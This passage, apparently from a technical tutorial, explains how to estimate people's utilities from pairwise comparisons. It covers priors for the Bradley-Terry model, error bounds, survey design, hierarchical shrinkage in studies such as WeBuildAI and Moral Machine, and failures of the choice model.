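The Bayesian remedy is to start with a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes which scores are plausible before the person has answered anything. Bayes' theorem then gives

p(θ | answers) ∝ p(θ) × P(answers | θ).

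The estimate is the set of scores that is most probable under this *posterior* distribution. If the scores have independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance s², the logarithm of their joint prior is −Σ θ(a)²/(2s²) plus a constant. This is the ridge penalty with κ = 1/s². A flat prior gives maximum likelihood again, including its infinite estimates.

Newman prefers a *logistic* prior. It assumes that an option's chance of beating an average option, one with a logit score of 0, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. In logit scores this gives the density

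p(θ) = e^θ / (1 + e^θ)² = [e^θ / (1 + e^θ)] × [1 / (1 + e^θ)].

The first factor is the probability of beating the average option once, and the second is the probability of losing to it once. Using this prior is therefore the same as adding two made-up answers for each real option, one win and one loss against an imaginary average option. Zermelo's update becomes

v(a) = (W(a) + 1) / (2 / (v(a) + 1) + Σ [n(a, b) / (v(a) + v(b))]).

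Every option now has a win and a loss against the imaginary one, so Ford's condition always holds.

Whelan proposes four requirements for a prior. It should treat all the options alike, its probabilities should add up to a finite total, reversing every answer should reverse the scores, and adding an option that nobody compares with anything should make no difference to the others. Normal priors and a family that includes the logistic one meet all four if every option gets the same prior. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice in Bayesian statistics, fails the fourth. If we compare two options twice, it gives a 25% chance that each wins once, but this falls to 22% when we add a third option without comparing it with either.

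Sometimes the structure of the options supplies extra information. Chen and Liu, who study choices between gambles, require the fitted utility of money to rise with the amount, and to rise more slowly as the amount grows. Options such as A, B and C have no such natural order, so the extra information has to come from a penalty or prior.

The table below shows how much it affects the estimates. Each entry is the fitted gap between C and B, whose true value is 1.5. In the first column of results, person 3 answers one question per pair and prefers C to B, B to A and C to A. The second column uses the 60 answers from the start of this section.

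| Method | One question per pair | 20 questions per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | infinite | 1.42 |
| Normal prior, variance 100 (κ = 0.01) | 3.39 | 1.42 |
| Normal prior, variance 10 (κ = 0.1) | 1.76 | 1.39 |
| Logistic prior | 0.91 | 1.32 |
| Normal prior, variance 1 (κ = 1) | 0.59 | 1.21 |

The choice of prior matters only moderately with 60 answers, but with three it changes the gap nearly sixfold, even though the answers are the same in every row. For the logistic prior, this is because it adds six made-up answers, which is twice the number of real answers when there are three and a tenth of the number when there are 60.

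Even with a very weak prior, the analyst's choice of variance determines the size of the fitted gap, because the gap after three consistent answers grows without limit as the variance grows. Vojnovic, Yun and Zhou (2020), in *Convergence Rates of Gradient Descent and MM Algorithms for Bradley-Terry Models*, show that fitting can also become arbitrarily slow as the prior gets weaker. A better-founded choice would use evidence about how widely utilities usually vary, for example from other people's answers.

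With one question per pair, the prior also determines the relative sizes of the gaps. In every row with a finite estimate, B lies exactly halfway between A and C. Any prior that meets Whelan's requirements puts the middle option halfway after three consistent answers, whatever the person's true utilities, so the spacing is right for person 3 only by coincidence. Persons 1 and 2 both rank A over B over C, so they get identical scores if both answer consistently. The equal spacing is correct for person 1, whose true utilities are 4, 2.5 and 1, but not for person 2, whose true utilities of 4, 2.5 and 2 make the gap between A and B three times the gap between B and C.

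## How large the error is for a given number of comparisons

Person 3's 60 answers gave a fitted gap of 1.42 between A and B, which was luckily close to the true gap of 1.5. If we could ask person 3 the same 60 questions afresh many times and refit the scores each time, the fitted gap would typically miss the true gap by about 0.5, or a third of the true gap. We can calculate this typical error before running a survey if we have a rough idea of the choice probabilities.

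### One pair of options

Suppose we ask a person to compare the same two options K times, and each time they pick the better one with probability P. If they pick it w times, the fitted utility gap is the logarithm of the observed odds, log(w / (K − w)). We can derive its variance in three steps.

1. The share of wins, w/K, has variance P(1 − P)/K, like the share of heads in K tosses of a biased coin.
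2. The slope of log(P / (1 − P)) is 1 / (P(1 − P)), so a small error in the share becomes an error in the gap that is larger by this factor.
3. The variance grows by the square of the factor, which gives

   variance of the fitted gap ≈ 1 / (K P(1 − P)).

The denominator, called the *Fisher information*, is the curvature of the log-likelihood from the previous section with its sign reversed. When the peak is sharply curved, only gaps close to the best-fitting one fit the answers almost as well.

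The square root of the variance is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. The table shows how the standard error depends on the true gap.

| True gap | Chance of picking the better option | Standard error after 20 questions | Questions needed for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.45 | 16 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.50 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 82% | 0.58 | 27 |
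| 2 | 88% | 0.69 | 38 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.05 | 89 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.74 | 602 |

The size of a utility gap is hard to estimate when a person almost always chooses the same option, because the estimate depends on a few rare answers. In 20 questions about A and C, we expect person 3 to choose A about once. The fitted gap is 2.94 if they choose it once, 2.20 if they choose it twice, and infinite if they never choose it. When two options are evenly matched, going from 10 wins to 11 in 20 questions moves the fitted gap only from 0 to 0.20.

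For very close pairs, the standard error is small in absolute terms but large compared with the gap. After 20 questions, the standard error is 92% of a gap of 0.5, 34% of a gap of 2.4 and 55% of a gap of 5. This percentage is smallest at a gap of 2.4, where the person picks the better option 92% of the time.

### Several pairs as an electrical network

With three or more options, the answers about one pair also help estimate the utility gaps in other pairs. For example, person 3's choices between A and C and between B and C together give information about the gap between A and B. We combine the information from all the pairs in an *information matrix*. The entry for two different options is minus the information from their pair, and each diagonal entry is the total information from all the pairs that include that option. For person 3, with 20 questions on each pair, the matrix is as follows.

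| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.9 | −3.0 | −0.9 |
| B | −3.0 | 6.0 | −3.0 |
| C | −0.9 | −3.0 | 3.9 |

Every row of the matrix sums to zero because the answers contain no information about the offset. This matrix is the *weighted Laplacian* of the comparison graph.

The same matrix describes an electrical circuit, and Han, Luo and Xu (2026) use this analogy to analyse the errors in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*. We replace each pair with a wire whose conductance (the reciprocal of its resistance) is K P(1 − P). The variance of the difference between two fitted scores is the *effective resistance* between those two options, which is the resistance of the single wire that could replace the whole circuit between them. It equals xᵀL⁺x, where L⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the information matrix and x has a 1 for one option, a −1 for the other and zeros elsewhere.

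For B minus A, we can find it by the rules for simple circuits.

1. The direct wire between A and B has a conductance of 20 × 0.149 = 2.98.
2. The detour through C has two wires in a row, so their resistances add up. They are 1.11 for A–C and 0.34 for B–C, which makes 1.44, or a conductance of 0.69.
3. The direct wire and the detour run side by side, so their conductances add up to 3.68. The effective resistance is 1/3.68 = 0.27.

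The variance is therefore about 0.27 and the standard error about 0.52. The 40 questions that involve C reduce the variance by only 19%, from 0.34, because the indirect comparison through C includes the pair A and C, for which most answers favour the same option. For C minus A, the same method gives a variance of 0.42 and a standard error of 0.65.

These errors also make the relative sizes of the gaps uncertain. The standard error of B's fitted position between A and C is about 14% of the distance, so a 95% range around its true position, halfway, would run from roughly a quarter to three quarters of the way from A to C. After 60 answers we would know person 3's ranking with some confidence, but not whether B is nearly as bad as A or nearly as good as C.

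A better way of fitting the scores would not reduce the error much. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (Li and Xu, 2026) explains that, by the Cramér–Rao bound, no method that is right on average can have a lower variance than the information matrix implies. Maximum likelihood comes close to this limit once there are enough answers. *Uncertainty Quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Gao, Shen and Zhang, 2021) proves that, for large sets of options, maximum likelihood achieves the smallest possible total error, including the constant factor, and that the spectral method does not.

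### Confidence intervals and bias

In practice we don't know the true choice probabilities, so we calculate the standard error from the fitted ones. For person 3, this gives a standard error of 0.50, compared with 0.52 using the true probabilities. The errors are approximately normal when there are many answers per pair, so a 95% confidence interval for the gap between B and A is 1.42 ± 0.99, or 0.43 to 2.41. This means person 3 would pick B over A 61% of the time at the lower end of the interval and 92% at the upper end.

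When there are many options, each pair may have only a few answers, and the normal approximation then needs a separate proof. Gao and colleagues prove it for randomly chosen pairs, even when each option is compared with only a few others. They show that the error in an option's score is approximately its surplus of wins over the number expected from its true score, divided by its diagonal entry in the information matrix. They use this formula to construct confidence intervals for each option's rank. The formula is too crude for three options because it treats the errors in A's and B's scores as unrelated, which gives their difference a variance of 0.42 instead of 0.27.

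Fitted gaps are also slightly too wide on average. The log odds change faster as the share of wins approaches 100%, so extra wins by chance for the better option widen the gap more than the same number of extra losses narrow it. For a single pair, this bias is about (2P − 1) / (2K P(1 − P)). The bias for B minus A in person 3's survey is about 0.09 by Li and Xu's general formula. The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/K and the standard error only in proportion to 1/√K, so the bias is a minor problem for one person with 20 or more answers per pair.

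The bias matters more when we average over people, because random errors tend to cancel and biases don't. The average gap for 100 people like person 3 would have a standard error of 0.05, which is less than the bias. Having many options can have a similar effect. Han and colleagues consider two options that are never compared directly, but are each compared K times with every one of a set of intermediate options. Adding intermediate options reduces the random error in the estimated gap between the two, but leaves a bias of 3/(4K). With K = 20, the bias exceeds the standard error once there are more than about 320 intermediate options.

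The *Firth correction* removes most of the bias. It adds half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix to the log-likelihood, which is equivalent to using the Jeffreys prior. For a single pair, this adds half a win to each side. If B beats A 16 times out of 20, the fitted gap falls from log(16/4) = 1.39 to log(16.5/4.5) = 1.30. The correction also keeps every estimate finite, though it has the flaw Whelan identified in the Jeffreys prior.

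### Bounds for many options

Effective resistance gives the error for a particular survey and a particular person. We need general bounds to see how the error grows with the number of options. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, which also reported the experiments with online workers, bounds the *minimax* error, the smallest worst-case error that any method can guarantee. These bounds depend on the comparison graph through the eigenvalues of its Laplacian, so they show how the choice of pairs limits the accuracy of any method.

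Chen, Gao and Zhang (2020), in *Partial Recovery for Top-k Ranking*, give rates for ordinary maximum likelihood, without a penalty. Suppose there are m options, we include each pair in the survey with probability q, and we ask about each included pair K times. With high probability,

largest error in any one score ≤ C × √(log m / (m q K))

total error, √(sum of squared errors) ≤ C / √(q K),

where C is a constant. No method can improve on these rates by more than a constant factor. Dang and colleagues rely on estimation results of this kind when they feed fitted values into an allocation procedure.

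Each option appears in about mqK questions, so a typical error is of order 1/√(mqK). The first bound has an extra factor of √(log m) because the largest of many errors is bigger than a typical one. Since q and K appear only as a product, asking about 10% of the pairs 20 times each gives the same bound as asking about 40% of them five times each. However, q must be at least of order log m / m, or some options will probably have no connection to the rest.

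With m options and N questions in total, the largest error is of order √(m log m / N). Going from 10 options to 100 therefore takes about 20 times as many questions for the same accuracy.

Choosing pairs at random with equal probability makes proofs easier, but real surveys often ask about some options much more than others. Han and colleagues prove a bound for any fixed set of pairs, provided the graph is well enough connected. One term of the bound depends on the effective resistance between the two options in question, and the other depends on the *spectral gap*, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian, which measures how well connected the whole graph is. Counting each question as one unit of conductance, they also show that when the graph is well connected and no pair is asked about more than once, the resistance between two options is close to 1/d₁ + 1/d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are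 the numbers of questions that include each option. If few questions include an option, its utility will therefore be poorly estimated however many questions we ask about the others.

### Utilities that depend on features

If each option's utility is a weighted sum of its features, as in the heart-transplant procedure, we only have to estimate the weights, so adding more options adds no new unknowns. In the setting that Li and Xu study, the minimax error depends on the number of weights, d, and on how evenly the questions cover the combinations of features.

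The comparison graph no longer has to be connected, because the same weights determine the utility of every option. Suppose four options have the features (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing the first with the second measures the sum of the two weights, and comparing the third with the fourth measures their difference. Together these give both weights, even though no comparison links the two pairs.

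Li and Xu also show that getting a finite estimate takes fewer answers than getting an accurate one. If the questions cover the features evenly, on the order of d^(3/2) answers (ignoring logarithms) are enough for a finite fit with high probability. Their guarantee that the fit is about as accurate as possible can require on the order of d² answers, because with fewer the bias might dominate the error. Both numbers are sufficient conditions, so a survey could succeed with fewer answers. The saving also depends on the features including everything the person cares about.

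### What the constants hide

The constant C in these bounds depends on the range of the person's utilities, which is the gap in logit scores between their best and worst options. Chen and colleagues assume that this range is bounded, and note that the bounds would otherwise grow exponentially with it. As with lopsided pairs, this is because the information from one answer peaks at 1/4 when the options are evenly matched, and falls roughly in proportion to e^(−gap) when the gap is wide. Li and Xu prove that if the range has no limit, every method has an infinite worst-case error, however many answers it uses.

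The proven constants are also much too pessimistic to use for planning. In Wang and colleagues' bound, the factor that depends on the utilities is about 170 times larger for person 3 than for someone who is indifferent if we set B's score to zero, and about a million times larger if we set A's score to zero. Yet this choice changes neither the answers nor the fitted gaps. General bounds show how the error changes with the number of options and questions, but the effective resistance is a better guide to the size of the error in a particular survey.

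A person's range in logit scores also grows with their choice consistency. If person 3's consistency doubled from 1 to 2, the standard error for B minus A would rise from 0.52 to 1.03, but as a share of the gap between B and A it would barely change, from 35% to 34%. The share would be 54% at a consistency of 0.5, because the answers would be too noisy, and 47% at a consistency of 3, because person 3 would very rarely choose the worse option. The 47% figure understates the error, since many samples would give no finite estimate.

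### Which pairs to ask about

With a fixed number of questions, the choice of pairs can greatly affect the error. Here are three ways to choose the pairs for 60 questions to person 3.

| Questions on A–B, B–C, A–C | Standard error, B minus A | Standard error, C minus B | Standard error, C minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 20 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| 30, 30, 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| 30, 0, 30 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.86 |

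The second plan skips the lopsided pair and measures C against A through B. It minimises the sum of the three variances (*A-optimality*) and also maximises the joint information about all the gaps (*D-optimality*). The third plan compares everything with person 3's worst option and does much worse.

If we want only the gap between A and C, asking about that pair directly can be better than going through an intermediate option, B. With 40 questions, the direct comparison estimates the gap with a variance of 0.55, and going through B gives 0.67. Going through an option halfway between A and C gives the lower variance when the gap exceeds about 3.3.

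The second plan requires us to know roughly where the options stand, because otherwise we can't tell which pairs are lopsided. A practical survey would therefore start with an even spread of questions and adjust as the answers come in. The plan also leaves no cycle of questions, so we can't test the product rule. A few questions about A and C are worth asking to check the model, even though they add little precision.

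When utilities depend on weighted features, we may be able to learn the weights only if we choose which pairs to compare. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) shows that a researcher who chooses each pair can recover the weights efficiently, whether or not the answers contain errors. If the pairs instead come from an unknown random source, then for many such sources no reasonable number of answers is enough, even if the answers contain no errors. Random pairs might fail, for example, if one option in every pair is better on all the features, because everyone who values those features would then give the same answers, whatever their weights.

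Ge and colleagues cite an earlier result that maximum likelihood can still recover the weights from random pairs if people answer as the BTL model assumes and the pairs differ enough in every combination of features. A researcher who uses existing records of choices should first check that the pairs vary this much. Chen and Liu's error bounds for gambles similarly depend on the lotteries offered, so they can help researchers design the lotteries.

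### A question budget

We can now estimate how many answers a person must give. Let d be the number of unknowns, which is m − 1 for m unrelated options (the offset removes one) or the number of weights for options with features. For each question in the survey, multiply the variance of the estimated gap between its two options by the information the question contributes, P(1 − P). These products always add up to d, which follows from an identity that Li and Xu use to measure how evenly questions cover the features. Since P(1 − P) is never more than 1/4, the average variance over the N questions is at least 4d/N, whichever pairs are chosen.

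A realistic budget has to allow for lopsided pairs, and we can estimate their effect by asking some questions twice. The chance of getting the same answer both times is 1 − 2P(1 − P). If a person repeats a share r of their answers, the average information per question is therefore (1 − r)/2. When the survey measures all its gaps about equally well, this gives

N ≈ 2d / ((1 − r) × (standard error)²).

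For person 3, who repeats 77% of their answers, this rule gives a variance of 0.29 for 60 questions. The exact values are 0.27, 0.27 and 0.42. The table applies the rule to the repetition rates of 75–85% that Chen and Liu cite for risky choices, with standard errors in logit units.

| What we estimate | Unknowns | Questions for a standard error of 0.5 | Questions for a standard error of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
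| 3 options | 2 | 64–107 | 256–427 |
| 5 feature weights | 5 | 160–267 | 640–1,067 |
| 10 options | 9 | 288–480 | 1,152–1,920 |
| 50 options | 49 | 1,568–2,613 | 6,272–10,453 |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many comparisons. The painting specialists in the study by Zhao and colleagues took about 8.5 seconds per comparison. At that pace, the table entry with the fewest comparisons takes nine minutes. Estimating the utilities of ten options with a standard error of 0.25 takes three to five hours, which few respondents would accept.

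Some group decisions need far greater accuracy. In the running example, an error of 0.03 in one utility was enough to reverse the choice under Nash welfare. Reducing person 3's standard error for B minus A to 0.03 would take about 6,000 questions on each of the three pairs, or about 43 hours of answering. That figure assumes the answers are independent. Someone asked to choose between A and B for the hundredth time will probably remember their earlier answers, so further repetitions would add much less information than the formula implies.

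## Estimating many people from few answers each

Few respondents would spend three to five hours comparing ten options, and a real decision may involve hundreds of options and many people. Two methods require fewer answers from each person. The first describes all the options by the same few features and estimates how much a person cares about each feature. The second uses other people's answers to fill the gaps in a person's own.

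### Weights instead of scores

If an option has features x₁, …, x_d, a feature-based model gives it the utility

u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d,

where the weights w₁, …, w_d belong to one person. The choice between two options then depends only on the weighted differences between their features. The weights also give a utility to options that never appeared in a question.

The food-charity utilities that Pardeshi and colleagues use come from a model of this kind. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year's work with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit whose volunteers take surplus food from donors such as grocery stores to organisations such as food pantries. The charity wanted an algorithm to recommend a recipient for each donation. The researchers fitted 23 models: three for the charity's staff, eight for recipient organisations, six for volunteers (one of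 them for a couple who answered together) and six for donors. The utilities represent how much each participant thought a donation would benefit society, not how much it would benefit the participant.

In each question, participants chose which of two possible recipients should get the donation. Seven features described each recipient: travel time from the donor, number of clients, the clients' access to healthy food, the median income and poverty rate of their neighbourhood, the time since the last donation, and the number of donations in the past three months. The eighth feature was whether the donated food was a common or uncommon type. Participants who cared about the type got a separate model for each type. Everyone answered 40–50 questions in the first session, and 13 participants later answered another 50–100 to retrain their models.

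The charity had 380 eligible recipients, so giving each its own score would mean estimating 379 unknowns. By the budget rule from the previous section, a standard error of 0.5 would take 12,000–20,000 answers with separate scores, but only about 220–370 with seven weights. A hundred answers would give a standard error of 0.75–0.97 for a typical gap. An error of that size can make a coin toss look like a 73% preference. (These figures assume the BTL model. Lee and colleagues used Thurstone's, which predicted slightly better in their tests.)

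The saving depends on the formula being right. Several participants preferred medium-sized organisations to both small and large ones, which a single weight on size can't express. Adding squared features captured this pattern but slightly reduced accuracy on answers set aside for testing, most likely because the same answers had to determine more weights. More complicated polynomials did worse still, so Lee and colleagues kept the linear model. That makes sense for predicting choices, but it leaves an error in the utilities that more answers won't remove. Someone who likes medium-sized organisations may get a weight on size near zero, as if size didn't matter to them.

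### What prediction accuracy measures

To check the models, 14 participants each answered 50 new comparisons. The models correctly predicted between 56% and 94% of a participant's answers, averaging 83%, and half of them reached 90%. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019), which studies how voting rules cope with errors in such models, gives the accuracy as about 90% and the number of comparisons as roughly 100 per person. The 90% figure describes only the better half of the models in the original table.

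The average also obscures one clear failure. One volunteer's model predicted only 56% of the answers, which random guessing would match or beat about a quarter of the time. Scoring rules that the same volunteer had written by hand predicted 80%.

Even a high accuracy is weak evidence that the estimated utilities are close to the true ones. If we knew person 3's true utilities and always predicted the more likely answer, we would be right only 86% of the time across the three pairs, because person 3's choices are noisy. Some models that scored around 83% may therefore have been close to the best possible. But utilities of 1, 1.1 and 4 for A, B and C would also predict 86% of person 3's answers, even though they put B almost level with A when it is really halfway between A and C. A more informative test would be to check the predicted probabilities. Of the predictions a model makes with a probability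 of 70%, about 70% should be right.

### More weights than answers

On the Moral Machine website, visitors choose which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used 18.3 million of these choices to fit a separate model for each of 1.3 million people. Each model had 23 features, including the number of characters of each type and whether they were crossing legally, but the average person had answered only 14 questions.

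If a person gives fewer answers than there are weights, and no question repeats information from the others, some set of weights will always make all 14 predicted gaps favour the option the person chose. The maximum likelihood estimates are then infinite, as they were for person 3's three consistent answers, however noisy the person's choices are. A penalty would again largely determine the size of the estimates.

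Noothigattu and colleagues tested their fitting method on simulated voters, whose true weights they knew. With 20 voters and ten features, the fitted and true models chose the same group winner from five options 84.3% of the time when each voter made 30 comparisons, and 92.4% when each made 100. The fitted models are probably less accurate for individual voters, because some individual errors cancel out in the group's choice.

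They couldn't run the same test on the real data, since nobody knows the true weights of 1.3 million people. Instead, they averaged all the fitted weights into one model and checked whether it chose the same winners as a vote among the individual models. With two options, it did so 98.2% of the time. This shows that averaging loses little information, but not that the individual models are accurate, because the averaged model and the vote both contain the same estimation errors.

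Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 comparisons per person may be too few for accurate individual models. The average over 1.3 million people could still be accurate, because random errors largely cancel, though any bias remains. An accurate average would be enough to calculate a utilitarian sum, provided the weights are on a common scale, but not the minimum or Nash welfare, which depend on how utility is distributed among individuals.

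### Predicting choices and recovering weights

Ge and colleagues show theoretically that predicting which of two options a person truly prefers is easier than recovering the person's weights. If the answers contain no errors, the number of answers needed for prediction grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. This holds wherever the pairs come from, as long as the new pairs come from the same source as the old ones.

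If every question offers two nearly equal options, noise makes each answer almost random, and the number of answers needed for prediction can grow exponentially with the desired accuracy. Under the BTL and Thurstone models, a manageable number of answers is enough if the pairs are well spread over the features.

A model can predict choices well and still have the wrong weights. Lee and colleagues left out improbable combinations of features, such as a neighbourhood with both very high income and very high poverty. This kept the questions realistic but made the effects of income and poverty harder to separate. A model could put too much weight on poverty and too little on income and still predict most choices correctly, but its utilities would be wrong for any recipient that broke the usual pattern.

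Noise can even help recover the weights. When one option in every pair is better on all the features, error-free answers give no information about the weights. But someone who answers as the BTL model assumes will sometimes choose the worse option, and how often they do so shows how large the utility gap between the two options is.

A researcher who can choose the questions doesn't need to rely on such mistakes. Suppose there are two features, with positive weights that add to 1. The researcher first asks the person to choose between one unit of the first feature and one unit of the second, which shows whether the first weight is above or below 0.5. If it is below, the researcher offers one unit of the first against a third of a unit of the second, which shows whether the first weight is above 0.25. Each answer halves the remaining range, so seven correct answers narrow it to less than 0.01.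 When answers are noisy, Ge and colleagues repeat each question and use the majority answer. Later questions need more repetitions because they are closer to the point where the person is indifferent.

Requiring the weights to add up to 1 only sets the unit by convention, so the method doesn't show how strongly one person feels compared with another.

### Learning from the group

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) takes the other approach, fitting a *hierarchical model* to the Moral Machine data. The model assumes that each person's weights come from a normal distribution around a group average. It jointly estimates the average, each person's weights, how much the weights vary between people, and which weights tend to go together. For example, if people who put a high weight on saving infants usually do the same for pregnant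 women, an answer about one also provides information about the other.

The researchers fitted the hierarchical model to each person's first eight answers and used it to predict the next five. They repeated this with groups of 4 to 128 people. The predictions improved as the group grew, even though each person contributed only eight answers. When they fitted each person separately, adding people made no difference. The hierarchical model also predicted better than a model that gave everyone the same weights, so it captured differences between individuals as well as what the group had in common.

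Kim and colleagues found that 1,727 people in the United States answered faster when the model's prediction of their choice was more certain. This also fits the idea that predicted gaps reflect the strength of preferences. However, much of that certainty comes from the group average, so high certainty may mainly indicate dilemmas that are easy for everyone.

### The shrinkage formula

For a single utility gap, we can see exactly how a hierarchical model combines the two sources of information. Suppose the gap varies between people with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and that one person's own answers give an estimate x with standard error s. If both distributions are normal, the logarithm of the posterior for the true gap g is, up to a constant,

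−(x − g)² / (2s²) − (g − μ)² / (2τ²).

Setting the derivative to zero gives the most probable gap:

ĝ = ρx + (1 − ρ)μ, where ρ = τ² / (τ² + s²).

The estimate is a weighted average of the person's own result, with weight ρ, and the group mean. As the person gives more answers, ρ approaches 1. This pull towards the group mean is called *shrinkage*. It works like the normal prior used earlier for one person, except that other people's answers now determine the prior's centre and width. To estimate τ², we can subtract the part due to sampling error, s², from the variance of the fitted gaps across people.

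In the running example, the gaps between A and B are 1.5, 1.5 and −1.5, with a mean of 0.5. Suppose the three people come from a larger group with the same mean and a standard deviation τ of 1, and that person 3's answers happen to give exactly −1.5. With 20 answers per pair, the sampling variance s² is 0.27, so ρ is 0.79 and the estimate is −1.07. With five answers per pair, s² is 1.09, so ρ is 0.48 and the estimate is −0.46. The normal approximation is rough with so few answers. The estimate also depends on the assumed τ. If τ were 1.41, the actual standard deviation of the three gaps, the five-answer estimate would be −0.80.

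With even fewer answers, the group's preferences can outweigh a person's own answers. If we ask person 3 only to choose between A and B, and they choose B, their answer just cancels out the group's preference for A, so the estimated gap is exactly zero.

### What shrinkage does to the group

If we apply the same ρ to everyone, people look more alike because this multiplies each person's distance from the group mean by ρ. The average estimate is ρ times the average of the individual results plus (1 − ρ) times the group mean, so the average stays the same if the group mean comes from the same people.

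The table applies this to all three people, assuming that each person's own answers give their true gap. We ignore the fact that Person 2's standard error is slightly smaller than the others'. The last row shows the product of the utilities for A, which determines Nash welfare. Everyone's utility for B stays at 2.5, so the product for B is 15.6.

| | No shrinkage | 20 answers per pair | 5 answers per pair |
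|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between A and B, persons 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 1.29 | 0.98 |
| Gap between A and B, person 3 | −1.5 | −1.07 | −0.46 |
| Average gap | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Product of utilities for A | 16 | 20.5 | 24.7 |

Options A and B are almost tied under Nash welfare, but with five answers per pair A appears to win easily, because shrinkage makes person 3's loss look much smaller than it is. The utilitarian comparison depends only on the average gap, so it doesn't change.

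Shrinkage also affects people differently. With five answers per pair, it reduces the typical error for persons 1 and 2 from 1.04 to 0.72, but increases it for person 3 from 1.04 to 1.16. In general, it increases the expected squared error for people with unusual preferences, whose true gap is further than √(2τ² + s²) from the mean. It is still the best policy for a person about whom we know nothing else, since most people are closer to the mean than that.

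Sampling error makes people look more different than they are, so leaving the estimates unshrunk also distorts their spread. With five answers per pair, the standard deviation of the unshrunk estimates is about 45% too large, and that of the shrunk ones is 31% too small. Multiplying distances from the mean by √ρ instead of ρ gives the right standard deviation on average. The typical error per person is then 0.78, compared with 0.72 for full shrinkage and 1.04 for none. A researcher who wants to measure inequality might reasonably accept that small loss of accuracy relative to full shrinkage.

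Even the average can change if some people answer more questions than others. Suppose persons 1 and 2 answer 20 questions per pair and person 3 answers five. The estimated gaps are then 1.29, 1.29 and −0.46, and their average is 0.70 instead of 0.5. Person 3 has less influence because they answered fewer questions, even though the welfare function gives everyone equal weight.

One remedy is to pull each person's estimate towards the average of a smaller group of similar people, such as recipients or volunteers in the food study. Kim and colleagues suggest that a group could be a country or a culture, although their prediction test treated all respondents as one group. Using smaller groups preserves more of the differences between people, but the group averages are less certain, and the method still pulls estimates for people with unusual views towards their group's average.

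### Shared patterns

*Low-rank models* assume that everyone's utilities are mixtures of a few shared patterns. Apart from the offset, person i's utilities are

a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + a_k p_k,

where each pattern p lists a value for every option and is the same for everyone, while the coefficients a belong to person i. Earlier respondents' answers determine the patterns. A newcomer then has to answer only enough questions to estimate k coefficients, however many options there are. The pipeline in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* takes this approach.

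In the running example, the single pattern (1, 0, −1) fits persons 1 and 3 exactly, with coefficients of 1.5 and −1.5. It doesn't fit person 2, whose utility falls by 1.5 from A to B and by 0.5 from B to C. The pattern forces these gaps to be equal, and the least-squares fit makes both of them 1. This doubles the gap between B and C, although person 2 finds C nearly as good as B.

More answers from person 2 would not correct this, whereas shrinkage in a hierarchical model fades as answers accumulate. A second pattern would correct it, but two patterns can represent any utilities for three options, so the model would no longer reduce the number of questions needed. With many options, researchers can choose the number of patterns by testing predictions on new answers. They should check the results for each person, because a model can predict well on average but poorly for the few people whose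 preferences don't fit the patterns.

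## When people do not answer as the model assumes

Sampling error shrinks as a person gives more answers, but the error from a wrong choice model does not. If no set of scores reproduces a person's choice probabilities, the BTL fit still returns the scores that match each option's total wins. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* explains that if every pair comes up equally often, then with unlimited answers the fit ranks options by their *Borda score*, the average rate at which an option beats the others, whether or not the answers follow the BTL formula. The result concerns answers pooled from many people, but the proof uses only win rates, so it also holds for one person.

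### Similar options

Gérard Debreu gave the classic counterexample to Luce's axiom in a 1960 review of Luce's book. A listener chooses a Debussy recording over a recording of a Beethoven symphony 60% of the time. The listener also chooses Debussy 60% of the time over a second recording of the same symphony, under another conductor, and is indifferent between the two Beethovens. The Luce scores are 1.5 for Debussy and 1 for each Beethoven, so the axiom implies that the listener will choose Debussy from all three only 3/7 of the time, or 43%. But a second conductor gives the listener no reason to like Debussy less, so we would expect the listener to keep choosing Debussy near 60% of the time.

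This problem can't be detected from a survey that offers only pairs, because the scores fit all three pairs exactly. It also does no harm there unless someone uses the scores to predict choices from larger sets. Fitting scores to choices from larger sets is riskier. If the listener picks Debussy 60% of the time from all three recordings and each Beethoven recording 20% of the time, the fitted Luce scores are 3, 1 and 1. The logit gap between Debussy and either Beethoven recording rises from 0.41 to 1.10 only because the set includes a second Beethoven recording.

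Similarity between options can also distort utilities estimated from pairwise comparisons. Suppose someone is torn between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome, and we add a third option, the Paris trip with a small cash bonus. Even with the bonus, they still choose Paris over Rome about half the time, but they always choose the Paris trip with the bonus over the same trip without it. The BTL model assumes independent noise for each option, whereas a passing mood about Paris affects both Paris trips and cancels when they are compared.

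With 20 questions per pair, the fit puts the two Paris trips 1.5 logits apart, as far apart as person 3's A and B. It also predicts that the trip with the bonus will beat Rome 68% of the time, which is far enough from the observed 50% to show that the model is wrong. If we compared each Paris trip only with Rome, they would get equal scores, which is nearly right, so it is sensible not to compare near-duplicates directly with each other.

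### Intransitive choices

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, tested whether people's preferences can form a cycle. Tversky selected eight people who had given intransitive answers in a pre-test and had each of them judge every pair of five gambles 20 times. The gambles ranged from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. Pie charts showed the chances, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to pay. Several people mostly chose the bigger prize when the gambles were neighbours but the better chance when the gambles were far apart, so their majority choices formed a cycle.

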